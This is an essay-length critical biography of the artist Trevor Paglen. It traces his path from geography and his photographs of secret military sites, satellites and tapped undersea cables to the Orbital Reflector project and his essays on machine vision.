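# Trevor Paglen's career, from geography and secret military sites to machine vision

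## Art school, geography and the photographs of secret bases

Trevor Paglen (born 1974) is an American artist and writer. He made his name in the 2000s by photographing secret air bases from mountaintops many miles away, and spy satellites as they crossed the night sky. In the same years he helped expose extraordinary rendition, the CIA's practice after 2001 of seizing suspects and moving them to secret prisons or other states without legal process. Since about 2016 his main subject has been machine vision, the use of computers to interpret images, for example by naming objects or recognising faces. He has a doctorate in geography as well as an art degree, and his training in geography explains much of how he works.

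### From religious studies to geography

Paglen's first degree was in religious studies, from the University of California, Berkeley. The MacArthur Foundation's biography and the CV published by his San Francisco gallery, Jessica Silverman, date it to 1998, while Art21, which produces films about artists, gives 1996. He then earned an MFA from the School of the Art Institute of Chicago in 2002 and a PhD in geography from Berkeley in 2008.

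In *Trevor Paglen on Art in the Age of Mass Surveillance*, an interview on the podcast Time Sensitive, Paglen credited his Chicago adviser, Terri Kapsalis, for his turn to geography. She held that an artwork about plants should have something in it for a biologist that a layperson would miss. Many artists at the time were taking on the role of anthropologist or sociologist for a single project, and Paglen wondered, "what if you just also were that?" He added that he had no way to make a living and that a doctorate meant he could read books.

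Paglen's first supervisor at Berkeley was the geographer Allan Pred, according to Progressive Geographies' *Trevor Paglen* (2011). Paglen once complained to Pred that he had taken no methodology classes. In *Negative Dialectics in the Google Era* (2011), Paglen told the art historian Julian Stallabrass that Pred called cookie-cutter methods nonsense and advised him to keep researching until he could see from the material how to study it.

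Paglen's doctoral research began with the question of how a state creates places, programmes or even people that "don't exist", as he told a radio reporter in NHPR's *The Man Making Art From Government Surveillance*. In December 2008, the year of his doctorate, he lectured at Wesleyan University on "State Secrecy and the Limits of the Visible", as Drake (2008) reported in *Author, Researcher Speaks on Government Secrets*. He published the research as a book for general readers, *Blank Spots on the Map* (2009). In an interview, The Rumpus' *Trevor Paglen reveals the “Blank Spots on the Map”* (2009), he said that social scientists usually treat secrecy as a matter of bureaucracy and culture. His own thesis was that it also helps to think of secrecy as a landscape.

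### Experimental geography

Paglen's essay *Experimental Geography* (2009), published in The Brooklyn Rail, sets out the theory behind that thesis. It starts from two ideas that he thinks nearly all geographers share. One is materialism, the view that the world consists of stuff and that everything in it, from the weather to a Jackson Pollock painting, comes from stuff interacting. The other is the production of space, a phrase that the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre popularized in a 1974 book. It means that people make their surroundings, which then limit what people can do next.

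Paglen's example is the university where he was writing. A map shows it as a set of buildings, but it doesn't "happen" until students turn up, professors do research, staff register students and pay bills, legislators fund it and crews maintain the buildings. Its lectures, paperwork and grades then shape how all these people spend their days.

Paglen then applies the idea to his own work. A geographer who studies spaces also helps to make one, out of departments, conferences and books on shelves, and an artist who hangs a picture helps to make the space called the art world. Experimental geography is Paglen's term for art and research that recognise their part in making spaces and deliberately experiment with it. He takes its politics from the German critic Walter Benjamin, who in 1934 asked about a work's position within the relations of production of its time, rather than its attitude towards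 them, as other critics did. On that view, whether a photograph criticises the military matters less than where the photographer stood, who was there, and what standing there made possible.

If all human activity produces space, every artist is a geographer and the label distinguishes no one. Paglen narrows it by reserving the word "experimental" for people who know what they are doing and try to produce something new, "without guarantees". This still gives no test for whether a given work has produced a new space or just an exhibition. Others took up the term "experimental geography" anyway. The curator Nato Thompson says in Bookforum's *The New Geography* that he borrowed it from Paglen for a group show, and a journal's *Review of Experimental Geography* credits Paglen with coining it.

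The two axioms imply that a secret programme, like everything else in the world, is made of stuff. It needs land, buildings, a budget and people who travel to work each morning. The military can keep a base off the map, but the base still has a physical location that somebody can go and look at.

In the second half of the feedback loop, places shape people. Paglen writes that "blank spots on maps have generated blank spots in the law," and *Blank Spots on the Map* gives an example that Mother Jones (2009) retold. A contractor died in 1995 after inhaling toxic smoke at Area 51, the secret Air Force test site at Groom Lake in Nevada. His wife sued the federal government. The military claimed that the base "did not exist", and the court threw the case out.

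### From prisons to Area 51

Paglen's work on prisons led him to secret bases. For *Recording Carceral Landscapes* (1995–2004), he posed as a criminology student and went into California penitentiaries with a concealed microphone. He told Time Sensitive that the recordings were part of a larger question about where a prison's walls are. A prison has a barbed-wire fence, but it also depends on the company downtown that issues the bonds to build it and on the courthouses, and it affects the neighbourhoods that lose people to it. In this wider sense, the prison is "everywhere". This extends the argument about the university to prisons.

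The newer prisons were in remote areas, so Paglen spent a lot of time studying aerial images from the United States Geological Survey, the federal mapping agency. Some images were missing, and according to NHPR, spots were missing from the original negatives. Paglen told the magazine GOOD that he had found "a bona fide blank spot on the map". By then the United States was holding prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and it was becoming clear that it was also holding them at sites it did not acknowledge. He saw the same logic in these sites as in California's prison system. According to Adams (2017) in *Trevor Paglen*, he made the first of many camping trips to Area 51 in 2003, camping on the snow-topped Tikaboo Peak to see what was visible from there.

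### Limit telephotography

Paglen could see only a shimmer, and he built a method around it that he calls limit telephotography. It involves photographing restricted sites from many miles away with telescopes attached to cameras.

Paglen starts with research. *Documenting the Invisible* (Kafer, 2016) quotes him describing countless hours in libraries, sifting through documents and conducting interviews. Once he has a site, he needs a spot on public land with a clear line of sight to it. He looks for one using Google Earth, which shows which ridges overlook which valleys. He considers it a poor tool for spying because, as he told The Rumpus, an intelligence analyst cares less about a picture's resolution than about how close in time it is to the event, and Google Earth offers next to nothing on that measure. After finding a spot, he goes there and may camp in the desert for a week.

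Paglen took several years to work out the equipment. While he was studying for his qualifying exams, he read all day and spent his evenings experimenting with telescopes on the roof of his building at Berkeley, trying to photograph San Francisco airport across the bay. Photographer friends he asked for help looked at him as if he were nuts. He ended up using a telescope in place of the camera's lens. Kafer lists a standard Canon digital camera and optics with focal lengths of 1,300 to 7,000 mm, compared with about 300 mm for a typical telephoto lens on the same camera.

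Through a 300 mm lens, a building 10 metres wide and 20 miles (32 km) away forms an image about a tenth of a millimetre across on the camera's sensor. At 7,000 mm the image is about 2 mm across, which is easily large enough to work with. Astronomers measure apparent sizes this small in arcseconds, each 1/3,600 of a degree. At 20 miles one arcsecond covers about 16 cm, so the building spans about 64 arcseconds. In perfectly still air, a good telescope would show its doors and windows.

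During the day, the desert ground heats the air unevenly, and drifting pockets of warmer and cooler air bend light by different amounts, so every point of the building blurs and shimmers. An astronomer looking up sees through only a short stretch of dense lower air, but Paglen looks along the ground through twenty miles of it, with dust added. The amount of blur depends on the heat and the height of the line of sight. If it is 10 arcseconds, details smaller than 1.6 metres are lost, the building becomes a row of about six soft patches, and a person, some 3 arcseconds wide, disappears. A longer lens doesn't help, because it enlarges the blur along with the building.

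The same sums, done for the distances that Paglen gives for some of his photographs, explain why the series looks so uneven:

| Subject | Distance | One arcsecond covers | A 10 m building spans | A person 0.5 m wide spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at an air terminal, Las Vegas | 1 mile | 0.8 cm | 1,280 arcseconds | 64 arcseconds |
| Reaper drone, Indian Springs, Nevada | 2 miles | 1.6 cm | 640 | 32 |
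| Hangars, Tonopah Test Range, Nevada | 18 miles | 14 cm | 71 | 3.6 |
| Air base at Groom Lake, Nevada | 26 miles | 20 cm | 49 | 2.5 |
| Weapons proving ground, Dugway, Utah | 42 miles | 33 cm | 31 | 1.5 |

Paglen booked hotel rooms in Las Vegas to photograph the planes that carry workers to and from the secret bases. The close pictures show men stepping off aircraft, carrying briefcases and holding phones to their ears. A person a mile away takes up as much of the view as a 10-metre building 20 miles away, and the pictures taken from 26 miles show indistinct lights and some mountains. Paglen laughed and said "Nothing!" when an interviewer from The Rumpus, standing in front of the Groom Lake picture, asked what one could really see in it.

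Paglen also led several desert expeditions a year, as Kafer notes, reasoning that he could bring an audience to the landscape instead of the landscape to a gallery. A crew from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED went with him to the edge of the Tonopah range.

### The Other Night Sky

Satellites are easier to observe than bases in one respect, because nobody can block the public's view of the sky. Manaugh (2016) explains in *Tracking Earth's Secret Spy Satellites* that the public can learn when and where a spy satellite is launched, but the government doesn't disclose where it goes next or what it does there. A loose group of hobbyists supplies the missing information. Paglen puts their number at about a dozen worldwide, and the one he learned most from, Ted Molczan, works from a balcony in Toronto with binoculars.

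Their method needs no secret information. A satellite still catches sunlight after the ground below has gone dark, so it appears as a moving point of light. The observer notes the exact time at which it passes known stars, which gives its direction at that moment. Several such timings determine the orbit, and software then predicts when the satellite will next pass over a given place. The observers have to keep taking new timings because drag from thin air changes the orbits of the lower satellites and operators move satellites.

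For *The Other Night Sky*, shown at the Berkeley Art Museum in 2008, Paglen used these data to choose a place and time, then left the shutter open as the satellite passed. In a long exposure, the stars draw arcs as the Earth turns, and the satellite draws a line across them. According to ArtReview, he tracked 189 classified American satellites and used a computer-controlled motorised tripod. One picture shows Half Dome, the granite peak in Yosemite, under the trail of the reconnaissance satellite Keyhole Improved Crystal. He chose such places because photographers like Timothy O'Sullivan and Carleton Watkins worked there in the nineteenth century, often, he says, on survey missions that the Department of War paid for. People now hang those photographs as landscape art. Paglen wants viewers to see the satellite's photography as a later part of the same tradition.

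Several other streaks cross the Half Dome picture. They are aeroplanes, and the satellite's streak can't be distinguished from them by appearance alone. Its identification depends on a prediction of where the satellite would be, which could have been wrong. Paglen told Adams that a personal highlight was the first time he worked out where a surveillance satellite would be, went outside, and "it showed up".

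His talks with Molczan also led to *The Last Pictures* (2012). Communications satellites 36,000 km up never fall back to Earth, so Paglen decided to put photographs on one. He had a hundred of them etched onto a disc built to last for billions of years, and sent it into orbit on the satellite EchoStar XVI. He thinks of such satellites as monuments that will outlive the people who launched them.

### Torture Taxi and the prison near Kabul

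Rendition, like a secret base, was hard to hide completely, because prisoners had to travel in real aeroplanes. A civilian aircraft carries a registration number on its tail, which can be traced to a registered owner. The CIA used front companies as the owners, and their records listed officers who existed only on paper. Mother Jones describes Paglen at a post office box, investigating 168 "sterile identities" that the agency maintained. He did this work with the investigative journalist A. C. Thompson, an old friend from the East Bay punk scene, and says he owes Thompson as much as he owes his Berkeley advisers. Their book, *Torture Taxi* (2006), was the first to describe the rendition programme systematically, according to Scripps College's *Trevor Paglen*.

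The flights pointed to prisons, and in 2006 the two men spent a couple of weeks in Afghanistan, where they and others, including people at Human Rights Watch, strongly suspected that the CIA was running one outside Kabul. They interviewed former prisoners, local journalists, and aid and human rights workers. They had trouble finding a taxi driver for the last leg because it followed a back road north-east that, according to *Secret state* (2014), had seen no regular traffic for more than thirty years. Paglen photographed the site and later captioned the picture "The Salt Pit". In a 2015 interview with Jonathan Blaustein, he said the place had since been confirmed as a CIA prison, but didn't say who had confirmed it.

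Paglen also produced a lighter book in these years, *I Could Tell You But Then You Would Have to be Destroyed by Me*, which collects the embroidered patches that military units wear even when their work is secret. Some are jokes about aliens, while others contain information about the unit's work. The Red Hats, by Paglen's account, were test pilots who flew Soviet MiGs that the United States had acquired. Their patch has a bear, the slogan "More with less" and six stars, which stand for five plus one, a reference to Area 51.

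*Blank Spots on the Map* brings all this together, from the Manhattan Project through the CIA's bases in Honduras to Kabul. Paglen admits that it covers each episode briefly, since he wanted to collect them in one place. Secrecy, he writes, is "a tool of kings" that modern executives have inherited. Steven Aftergood's review for the Federation of American Scientists quotes the book's conclusion that the country has come to depend on "spaces that lie outside the rule of law". Paglen doubts that legislation alone can fix this. Congress passed oversight laws after investigating the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, but within a few years the Reagan administration was finding ways around them, up to the Iran-Contra affair. So he also wants remedies that act on places, and his clearest example is shutting down the secret prisons. Someone with legal authority would still have to order that, which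 is perhaps why he talks about adding to the legislative approach rather than replacing it.

### Do blurred pictures prove anything?

The photographs, which later hung in the Smithsonian survey *Sites Unseen*, have always drawn the objection that they are lovely but show very little. Stallabrass put it to Paglen that he seemed to be spying on unaccountable power for the benefit of citizens, yet the heat haze made the results resemble paintings, anywhere from Edward Hopper to colour-field abstraction. Kafer asks whether the beauty neutralises the politics.

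Paglen has said that his photographs are "useless as evidence" and that he doesn't make them to reveal information. This understates their value as evidence. Stallabrass points out that some of them show the tail numbers of aircraft, which is the kind of detail that an investigator of front companies needs, and anyone with the right orbital data can check a satellite trail against the time of the exposure.

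Paglen defends the blurred photographs because they both offer evidence of a secret satellite and cast doubt on it, since the viewer can't tell the streak from a scratch on the negative. A viewer who believes the picture anyway has to wonder what somebody did to get it, and ends up thinking about how anyone comes to know such things. Paglen also rejects the idea that sharper images would settle matters. The photographs from Abu Ghraib, the American prison in Iraq, showed horrible abuse in plain detail, but they could not show that the abuse was policy, and Donald Rumsfeld, then the defence secretary, could blame it on a few bad apples.

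Kafer goes further and treats the blur itself as a record. Distance and air caused it, so it is good evidence of how far away the public has to stand. The blur does show the distance, but a supermarket photographed from 26 miles away would shimmer in the same way. Only the caption tells viewers that the site is secret, so they have to trust the caption and the research behind it.

Paglen puts more weight on the act of taking the photographs. He told Stallabrass that photographing a secret base "means insisting on the right to do it". He is careful to stay within the law, and Michael O'Hanlon, a security specialist at the Brookings Institution who had sat on a CIA advisory board, told NHPR that he had a hard time seeing how the work could do major damage. Even so, Paglen says he runs into the authorities every time he goes out, which is a reason to keep exercising the right.

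The Kabul trip is the best test of the objection. Two weeks of interviews located the prison, and the photograph came afterwards. Paglen put the proof in his books and used the picture for something else, and he calls the two forms "incommensurate". The complaint about beauty is harder to answer. Open!'s *Culture of Control* offers a sympathetic reading, in which works like these help people to "stay with the secret as secret" and not rush towards revelation and reform. Stallabrass worried that this can lead artists to take something people fear, make it vast and awe-inspiring, and offer it for enjoyment. When he asked how Paglen's night skies avoid this, Paglen said that he wasn't sure he was the person to theorise it, and that he felt it more than he could explain it.

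## Citizenfour, the MacArthur Fellowship and the Smithsonian survey

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large archive of classified documents. The documents showed that the agency and its foreign partners were collecting telephone and internet data in bulk, including Americans' call records. Laura Poitras's documentary *Citizenfour* (2014) shows her and the reporters Glenn Greenwald and Ewen MacAskill meeting Snowden in a Hong Kong hotel room, and then the reaction to what they published.

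Until then, Paglen had worked out secret programmes from small clues such as tail numbers and satellite timings. Now he could start from the agencies' internal papers, as he did for much of his work over the next few years.

### Paglen's part in the film

Paglen told Blaustein in 2015 that he had shot about 90 hours of footage for Citizenfour in 12 or 15 places, including sites in Germany and Britain. Many of the film's landscapes are his, though Poitras shot those of Rio de Janeiro. He also used the filming to research how mass surveillance works physically and which places it depends on, even if a camera would record nothing suspicious there. He and Poitras agreed that he could keep whatever footage the film didn't use.

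The credits fit this account. The Amsterdam documentary festival IDFA's page *CITIZENFOUR* (2014) lists Poitras, Kirsten Johnson, Katy Scoggin and Paglen as cinematographers. The film won the Academy Award for best documentary feature in 2015. The award went to its director and producers, whom the Academy's *Onstage Speech Transcript* names as Poitras, Mathilde Bonnefoy and Dirk Wilutzky. Some biographies, including Blaustein's introduction to the interview, credit Paglen with an Oscar. Paglen Studio's more careful biography says he contributed "research and cinematography" to an Oscar-winning film.

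### The agencies from the air

Newspapers had almost no images to illustrate the Snowden story. Paglen complained in *Overhead* (2014) that article after article used the same photograph of NSA headquarters, which the agency had supplied and which seemed to date from the 1970s. Trees surround the building, so a photographer on the ground can capture little of it.

In November 2013 Paglen rented a helicopter and photographed the headquarters of the NSA at night, along with those of the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs spy satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses their images. The CIA turned down his repeated requests to photograph its building. In the Art21 film about the flight, Paglen says that people came to the airport to watch, and that the helicopter's owner drove around looking for the "NSA guys" and gave them brownies. He thinks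 the people watching were phoning headquarters to have lights switched on and off.

Paglen generally dislikes bird's-eye views because they imply mastery over what is below. According to Art21, he made an exception here to suggest that the public could have some power over the NSA. The pictures reveal nothing about any programme, and Paglen concedes that a surveillance apparatus doesn't really look like anything. But he put them in the public domain, so anyone could use them without crediting him, and editors no longer had to rely on the agency's own picture of itself. This small practical change is the kind Paglen had in mind when he borrowed Walter Benjamin's question about a work's place in the relations of production.

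### 89 Landscapes

The unused footage became *89 Landscapes* (2015), a 24-minute video on two adjoining screens with a total width of about nine metres. Paglen writes in *89 Landscapes* (2020) that every scene has some connection to the NSA's surveillance infrastructure. In the opening, the camera zooms in on domes shimmering beyond a green field, then on antennas among farmers' fields above a cliff. Next it shows an expensive block of flats at night and settles on one window, where people are cooking dinner and pouring drinks (Kalinovski, 2015).

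Paglen had objected when Blaustein described his method as spying on the spies. He said that a citizen looking at how a supposedly democratic state operates is doing something fundamentally different from a state secretly watching its citizens, and added, "I'm not doing it in secret." The window scene makes that distinction less clear because, as far as a viewer can tell, the people in it are private residents who don't know about the camera. That may well make it the most effective scene, since the antennas show where surveillance happens and the window gives some sense of what it is like to do it.

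Critics heard the soundtrack differently. In the New York Times review *Trevor Paglen Brings Surveillance to Metro Pictures* (2015), Schwendener found the video beautiful but complained of "Hollywood bombast" that pushed viewers to be afraid. When the Smithsonian showed the piece three years later, Talia Shabtay wrote in caa.reviews that its white noise spilled into the next gallery, where Paglen's photographs of drones hung, and resembled the whir of an unseen aircraft.

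### Photographing a tapped cable

Snowden and Bill Binney, an earlier NSA whistleblower, kept stressing the importance of the places where undersea cables come ashore. Paglen told Blaustein that he had never heard of them.

Paglen's essay *Some Sketches on Vertical Geographies* (2016) explains why undersea cables and their landing stations matter for surveillance. More than 300 cables were carrying data across the ocean floor that year. Each usually ends at a landing station, typically a windowless building. The station sends three or four thousand volts down the cable to power its amplifiers and in many cases connects it to the network on land. Everything on the cable has to pass through the station, so it is an efficient place to listen. NSA documents use code names for the telephone companies that cooperate, such as FAIRVIEW for AT&T and STORMBREW for Verizon. Florida is especially useful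 to the NSA because many cables between Europe and South America run through it. In VICE's *Photographs of the Underwater Telecommunication Cables Tapped by the NSA*, Paglen gives the example of a conversation between someone in Portugal and someone in Argentina, which the NSA can pick up on American soil.

Paglen first had to match code words to actual cables. According to GeoGarage (2016), he spent two years comparing the leaked files with telecom documents, maritime charts and filings at the US Federal Communications Commission. From these he worked out roughly where the cables landed. Paglen recalls in *Undersea Cables* that to see one underwater, he needed a spot no deeper than about 120 feet (37 metres), with fairly clear water and no sand covering the cable. Charts that warn ships where not to drop anchor gave him a cable's position to within a couple of hundred yards, and reef maps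 showed where it was likely to emerge from the seabed.

He turned these into search patterns. As he explained to Small, in *Trevor Paglen Dives Deep*, a diver who swam from one GPS coordinate to another should cross some cables on the way. Because a cable is a long line, a straight 400-yard swim across its course should meet it even if the chart is off by 200 yards in either direction, provided that the cable isn't buried. Paglen took a scuba class in Berlin in the spring of 2015 and flew to Florida to get certified. The next day he dived off Miami Beach and found the cable within minutes.

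The photographs show dim blue-green water, some reef and an unremarkable tube. Allison wrote in *Trevor Paglen at Metro Pictures* that they looked more like colour-field paintings than surveys. Their titles name the cable and describe it as tapped, as in *Columbus III, NSA/GCHQ-Tapped Undersea Cable, Atlantic Ocean* (GCHQ is the NSA's British counterpart). Finding the cable so quickly is good evidence that Paglen had the location right, and anyone with the charts and a diving certificate could check it. But finding it is not evidence of a tap, because if the NSA copies the data inside the landing station, with the company's help, the cable offshore will look exactly like an untapped one. Paglen told VICE that there was "nothing to see", and that the case for the tap rests on his documents.

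The photographs of blurred air bases had the same problem, since viewers had to trust the caption. Paglen dealt with it differently in a companion series on the landing sites. Each work pairs a photograph of a shoreline with a nautical chart of the same place, onto which he collaged documents from the Snowden archive, as the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *NSA-Tapped Fiber Optic Cable Landing Site, Keawaula, Hawaii, United States* describes. He had exhibited the picture of the Kabul prison but kept the proof in his books, whereas here he exhibited both together. One of the photographs shows people enjoying a Long Island beach. In an interview with Brown, in *In a world full of surveillance, artist Trevor Paglen stares back*, Paglen called it "a little bit of a trick" because its actual subject does not appear in it.

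Schwendener thought the cable photographs were "a little retrograde" as art and too close to the work of Andreas Gursky and Catherine Opie, well-known photographers of the 1980s and 1990s. She still praised the exhibition because she thought few artists were using such a platform to question what governments do with technology.

### Autonomy Cube

The same 2015 exhibition included *Autonomy Cube*, which Paglen made with Jacob Appelbaum, a digital rights activist. It is a clear acrylic block, 35 cm on each side, containing computer boards that provide free Wi-Fi. The first cube went to a museum in Oldenburg, Germany, in 2014.

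When a visitor joins the network, the cube sends all their traffic through Tor, a free system for using the internet anonymously. Tor wraps the data in layers of encryption and passes it along a chain of relays, normally three computers run by volunteers. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the data next. Among the relays, only the first receives the address the data came from, and only the last receives its final destination. The website receives the last relay's address instead of the visitor's. The cube is also a relay, so the museum's internet connection helps hide the traffic of strangers elsewhere in the world.

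Small's claim that the cube makes it impossible to spy on a person's activities is too strong. Someone who can watch data entering and leaving Tor can try to match the two by timing, and an agency with taps on many cables is better placed than most to do that. Visitors who log in to an email account also identify themselves to the email company. Paglen told Blaustein, more modestly, that Tor's design makes *mass* surveillance very difficult.

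He was also modest about art. "I don't think art, in and of itself, can change anything at all," he said in the same interview. In his view, it can point to something worth looking at and give people permission to look, and they may then develop a language for thinking about it. It can't argue a thesis with evidence as an op-ed can, and when an artist is too sure of what a work means, its meaning tends to go in the opposite direction. He told Small that working out policy was a job for groups like the American Civil Liberties Union.

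Paglen told Small bluntly that mass surveillance amounts to a switch that a future president could flick to create a totalitarian state, and his policy view was "don't build that switch in the first place." He doesn't expect to make that case with a photograph of a cable. *Autonomy Cube* fits his theory less well because it carries people's traffic whether or not anyone in the museum looks at it.

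### The MacArthur Fellowship and Sites Unseen

In October 2017 Paglen won a MacArthur Fellowship, which pays $625,000 over five years for the recipient to spend freely. The MacArthur Foundation's *Artist and Geographer Trevor Paglen* (2017) cites his work documenting "the hidden operations of covert government projects" and his attention to human rights under mass surveillance. In its longer statement, the foundation credits him with equipping viewers "with the knowledge to hold power accountable", which is a good deal more than Paglen had claimed for art two years earlier.

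The Smithsonian American Art Museum in Washington opened *Sites Unseen*, a survey of Paglen's career, in June 2018. It ran until 6 January 2019 and was then due to be at the Museum of Contemporary Art San Diego from February to June. John Jacob, the Smithsonian museum's curator for photography, showed more than a hundred works in over twice the space it normally gives special exhibitions. They included Paglen's pictures of desert bases, satellite trails, cables and agency headquarters, and a series in which drones appear as specks in enormous coloured skies. One wall listed code names of secret operations, from "Able Ally" to "Zodiac Beauchamp". The survey also included a version of *Trinity Cube*. Paglen made the original, which stands inside the exclusion zone around the Fukushima nuclear plant, from irradiated glass found there and sand melted by the first atomic bomb test.

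Jacob wanted visitors to see all this as American landscape art. He told Smithsonian magazine, in *This Artist Dwells in the Clandestine World of Classified Secrets and Surveillance*, that the pictures "show something we're not meant to see". Paglen regards that secrecy as a symptom of the times. To connect the pictures to the landscape tradition, Jacob showed Timothy O'Sullivan's 1867 photograph of Pyramid Lake in Nevada with one that Paglen took there in 2009, in which a satellite crosses the stars. As in his Half Dome picture, Paglen was linking spy satellites to the survey photographers, and he added that now "the landscape is also taking a picture of me."

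The idea is attractive, but it fits Paglen's pictures of reconnaissance satellites that were still in service better than it fits the Pyramid Lake picture. Paglen told the magazine that this picture shows a spy satellite, but in the title he identifies it as a military weather satellite, with a catalogue number that dates its launch to 1973. By 2009 the satellite was 36 years old and had almost certainly stopped photographing anything.

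Jacob's catalogue essay takes a second approach, through experimental geography. Shabtay reports that he treats Paglen's photography as a way to investigate, and not just mirror, how secret places serve power. The exhibition ended with machine vision, including a ghostly portrait of the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon that Paglen produced with a face-recognition technique. Shabtay says the portrait loomed from across the room and dissolved as she approached. She admired how it connected face recognition to a longer history of vision and power, but noted that it was one of the show's only explicit references to race.

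In *Trevor Paglen reveals the hidden networks that rule our lives*, Caddell (2018) was less sure what the exposure was for. She thought the photographs' beauty "punctures paranoiac readings" and asked whether Paglen meant to educate people or to outrage them. The question was more pointed in Washington, where many of the museum's neighbours work in the buildings he photographs and hardly need an artist to reveal them. Full Bleed's *The Visible and The Invisible* (2018) noted that the American left, which had feared the intelligence agencies eight or nine years before, was now defending them against President Trump.

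### Orbital Reflector

Caddell thought the answer might lie in a model spacecraft in the show. After years of photographing other people's satellites, Paglen wanted to launch one with no military, commercial or scientific purpose. *Orbital Reflector*, which he developed with the Nevada Museum of Art, was a diamond-shaped balloon 100 feet (30 metres) long, made of thin reflective plastic and folded into a box the size of a brick. Cascone (2018), in *Trevor Paglen Is About to Launch a Reflective Sculpture Into Outer Space*, put the cost at $1.3 million. A gas cartridge would inflate the balloon about 360 miles up, where it would circle the Earth every 94 minutes. It would reflect sunlight and appear about as bright as a star in the Big Dipper, until it burned up in the atmosphere roughly three months later.

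In August 2018 Gizmodo ran an article headed "Hey Artists, Stop Putting Shiny Crap Into Space". Astronomers complained that bright objects with no use add to light pollution and can spoil observations. The article quoted the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell comparing such an object to a neon billboard outside one's bedroom window, but he had said this months earlier about *Humanity Star*, a mirror ball that Rocket Lab had launched in January. Gizmodo also wrote that Paglen's balloon was as long as a football field, which is about three times its actual length. The mistake may be Paglen's, because his website gives the length as 100 metres.

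Paglen replied by email in Artnet News' *Trevor Paglen Responds to Astronomers Who Criticize Space-Based Art*. He asked how, specifically, the sculpture would interfere. He said it was very unlikely to cross a telescope's field of view during an important observation, and that hundreds of other satellites and rocket parts go up every year. He wondered why people took offence at a sculpture and not at satellites used to target nuclear missiles.

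His best argument is the comparison with other satellites, since one more object for three months would have made little difference. His argument that the picture of an astronomer looking through a telescope is "pretty anachronistic" is weaker. Few professionals look through telescopes by eye now, but they do take long exposures, and passing satellites leave streaks across them, as Paglen's own photographs of the night sky show. He also argued that scientists could learn about space weather by tracking the balloon's orbit, which seems inconsistent with the balloon having no scientific purpose.

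Cascone worried that others would follow, and the company Reflect Orbital has. It wants to sell sunlight after dark, and in 2026 the FCC approved its test satellite. Scientific American's *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers* reports that the satellite could launch before the end of the year.

*Orbital Reflector* launched on 3 December 2018 on a SpaceX rocket carrying 64 satellites, according to Dezeen's *Trevor Paglen’s art installation in limbo in earth’s orbit*. The museum needed the FCC's permission to inflate the balloon. On 22 December the federal government partly shut down over Trump's demand for border wall funding, and it didn't fully reopen until 25 January. Artnet News reported that by then engineers had missed their chance to deploy the balloon.

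In *Orbital Reflector* (2020), Paglen attributes the failure to the shutdown alone. The museum gave two causes in a statement quoted by the Long Now Foundation. The rocket had released so many satellites at once that the Air Force couldn't tell them apart and didn't assign tracking numbers to many of them. The FCC couldn't approve the inflation without a number, and the agency wasn't available during the shutdown to advance the process. Because the crowded launch caused the tracking problem, the project might have failed even without the shutdown.

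The museum listed the sculpture as "an unrealized artwork". Its spokeswoman, Amanda Horn, still called the project a success in KNPR's *Unique Art From Nevada Museum Of Art Becomes Lost In Space* (2019), because it had led people to think of space as more than a place for armies and industry. Paglen went further in an essay quoted in e-flux Conversations' *Trevor Paglen on the Strange Fate of His Orbital Reflector Project*. He had aimed to raise the question of who may do what in space, and by that standard the failure was a "stellar success". It is hard to see what could have counted as a failure by that standard. Paglen's fundraising video had promised people a reason to look up at the sky, but as far as anyone knows the balloon was never released from its box.

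## The turn to machine vision, from Invisible Images to ImageNet Roulette

By 2017 Paglen had photographed spy satellites and undersea cables, but only from the outside. He told Jones, in *The Artist Trevor Paglen, the Surveillance State, and Your Life*, that he now wanted to see "what's going on inside that satellite", meaning what software does with the satellite's pictures. He told Stoilas (2018), in *Trevor Paglen lets you view the world as the machines see it*, that most of his earlier works show what a person sees from a particular place, while the new ones ask viewers to imagine that they are machines.

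Paglen turned to machine vision more gradually than his exhibitions suggest. In Paglen and Downey (2024), *Influencing machines*, a conversation with the writer Anthony Downey, he dates his serious interest in the subject to 2010 and 2011, before the Snowden leaks. The tools were hard to get, so he and his assistants assembled published code into a program they called Chair, which could show them, for example, roughly how a guided missile's software would process a cloud. A residency at Stanford later let him work with computer-vision researchers. In Paglen (2017), *500 Words*, he called computers that see without people a more significant development than the invention of photography.

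He also had a political motive. He told Adams in November 2017 that reason seemed to have left politics while "incredibly predatory institutions", including Facebook, were growing. It felt to him like a surrealist moment. Some of his work from that year includes vampires and zombies, and he admitted to Jones that he wouldn't have used such blatant imagery a couple of years before.

### "Invisible Images"

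Paglen set out his theory in an essay for The New Inquiry, *Invisible Images* (2016). The title is his term for images that machines make for machines to read, with no human viewer needed. He starts from a difference between film and digital photographs. Neither a person nor a machine can read an undeveloped roll of film. A program can read a digital photograph directly because it is a file of numbers, while a person needs software and a screen to see it. Once no person has to look, a company or a government can have images read on an enormous scale.

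Paglen claims that the "overwhelming majority" of images are now made by machines for other machines. He counts among these the pictures that people think they are making for each other. Users were uploading two billion photographs a day to Facebook's platforms, where a program called DeepFace could identify people with over 97 per cent accuracy. Family photographs had become a training set, the examples from which a machine-learning system learns.

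His second claim is that these images act on people instead of representing things to them. In January 2016 the company Vigilant Solutions signed contracts with several local governments in Texas. Vigilant gave the police number-plate cameras for their cars and access to its database of billions of vehicle locations, in exchange for records of outstanding warrants and unpaid court fees. When a camera detected a listed plate, an officer stopped the car and let the driver choose between arrest and paying by card on the spot, with a 25 per cent fee for Vigilant.

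Paglen then argues that criticism designed for human viewers fails against machine vision. Artists like Martha Rosler, who turned the cheerful image of the kitchen into a kind of prison, could challenge an image because its meaning was open to dispute. Paglen sees no such ambiguity in a system that converts a face into a category. Hiding from these systems doesn't work for long either, because engineers add the pictures that fool them to the next training set.

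He gives no figure for the first claim. It is plausible if every video frame counts as an image, because one camera running at 30 frames a second makes about 2.6 million a day. But in such a count, a frame that software discards at once has the same weight as a wedding photograph, so the total is a poor guide to which images matter more.

The Texas case is real, but a person is still involved at the decisive moment, and the fee comes from a contract. Cameras allowed police to check passing cars on a scale that no officer with a paper list could match. In another example, Paglen asks readers to imagine that Facebook spots an underage woman drinking beer and her car insurer raises her premium.

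The essay's claim that ambiguity "simply ceases to exist" also needs qualifying. Paglen described to Jones a program that rated a woman's face 85.11 per cent female in one frame and 66.44 per cent in another. Those scores show a good deal of uncertainty, but the program can only rate faces on the scale it was given. Paglen makes his point better when he asks who decided what 100 per cent female looks like.

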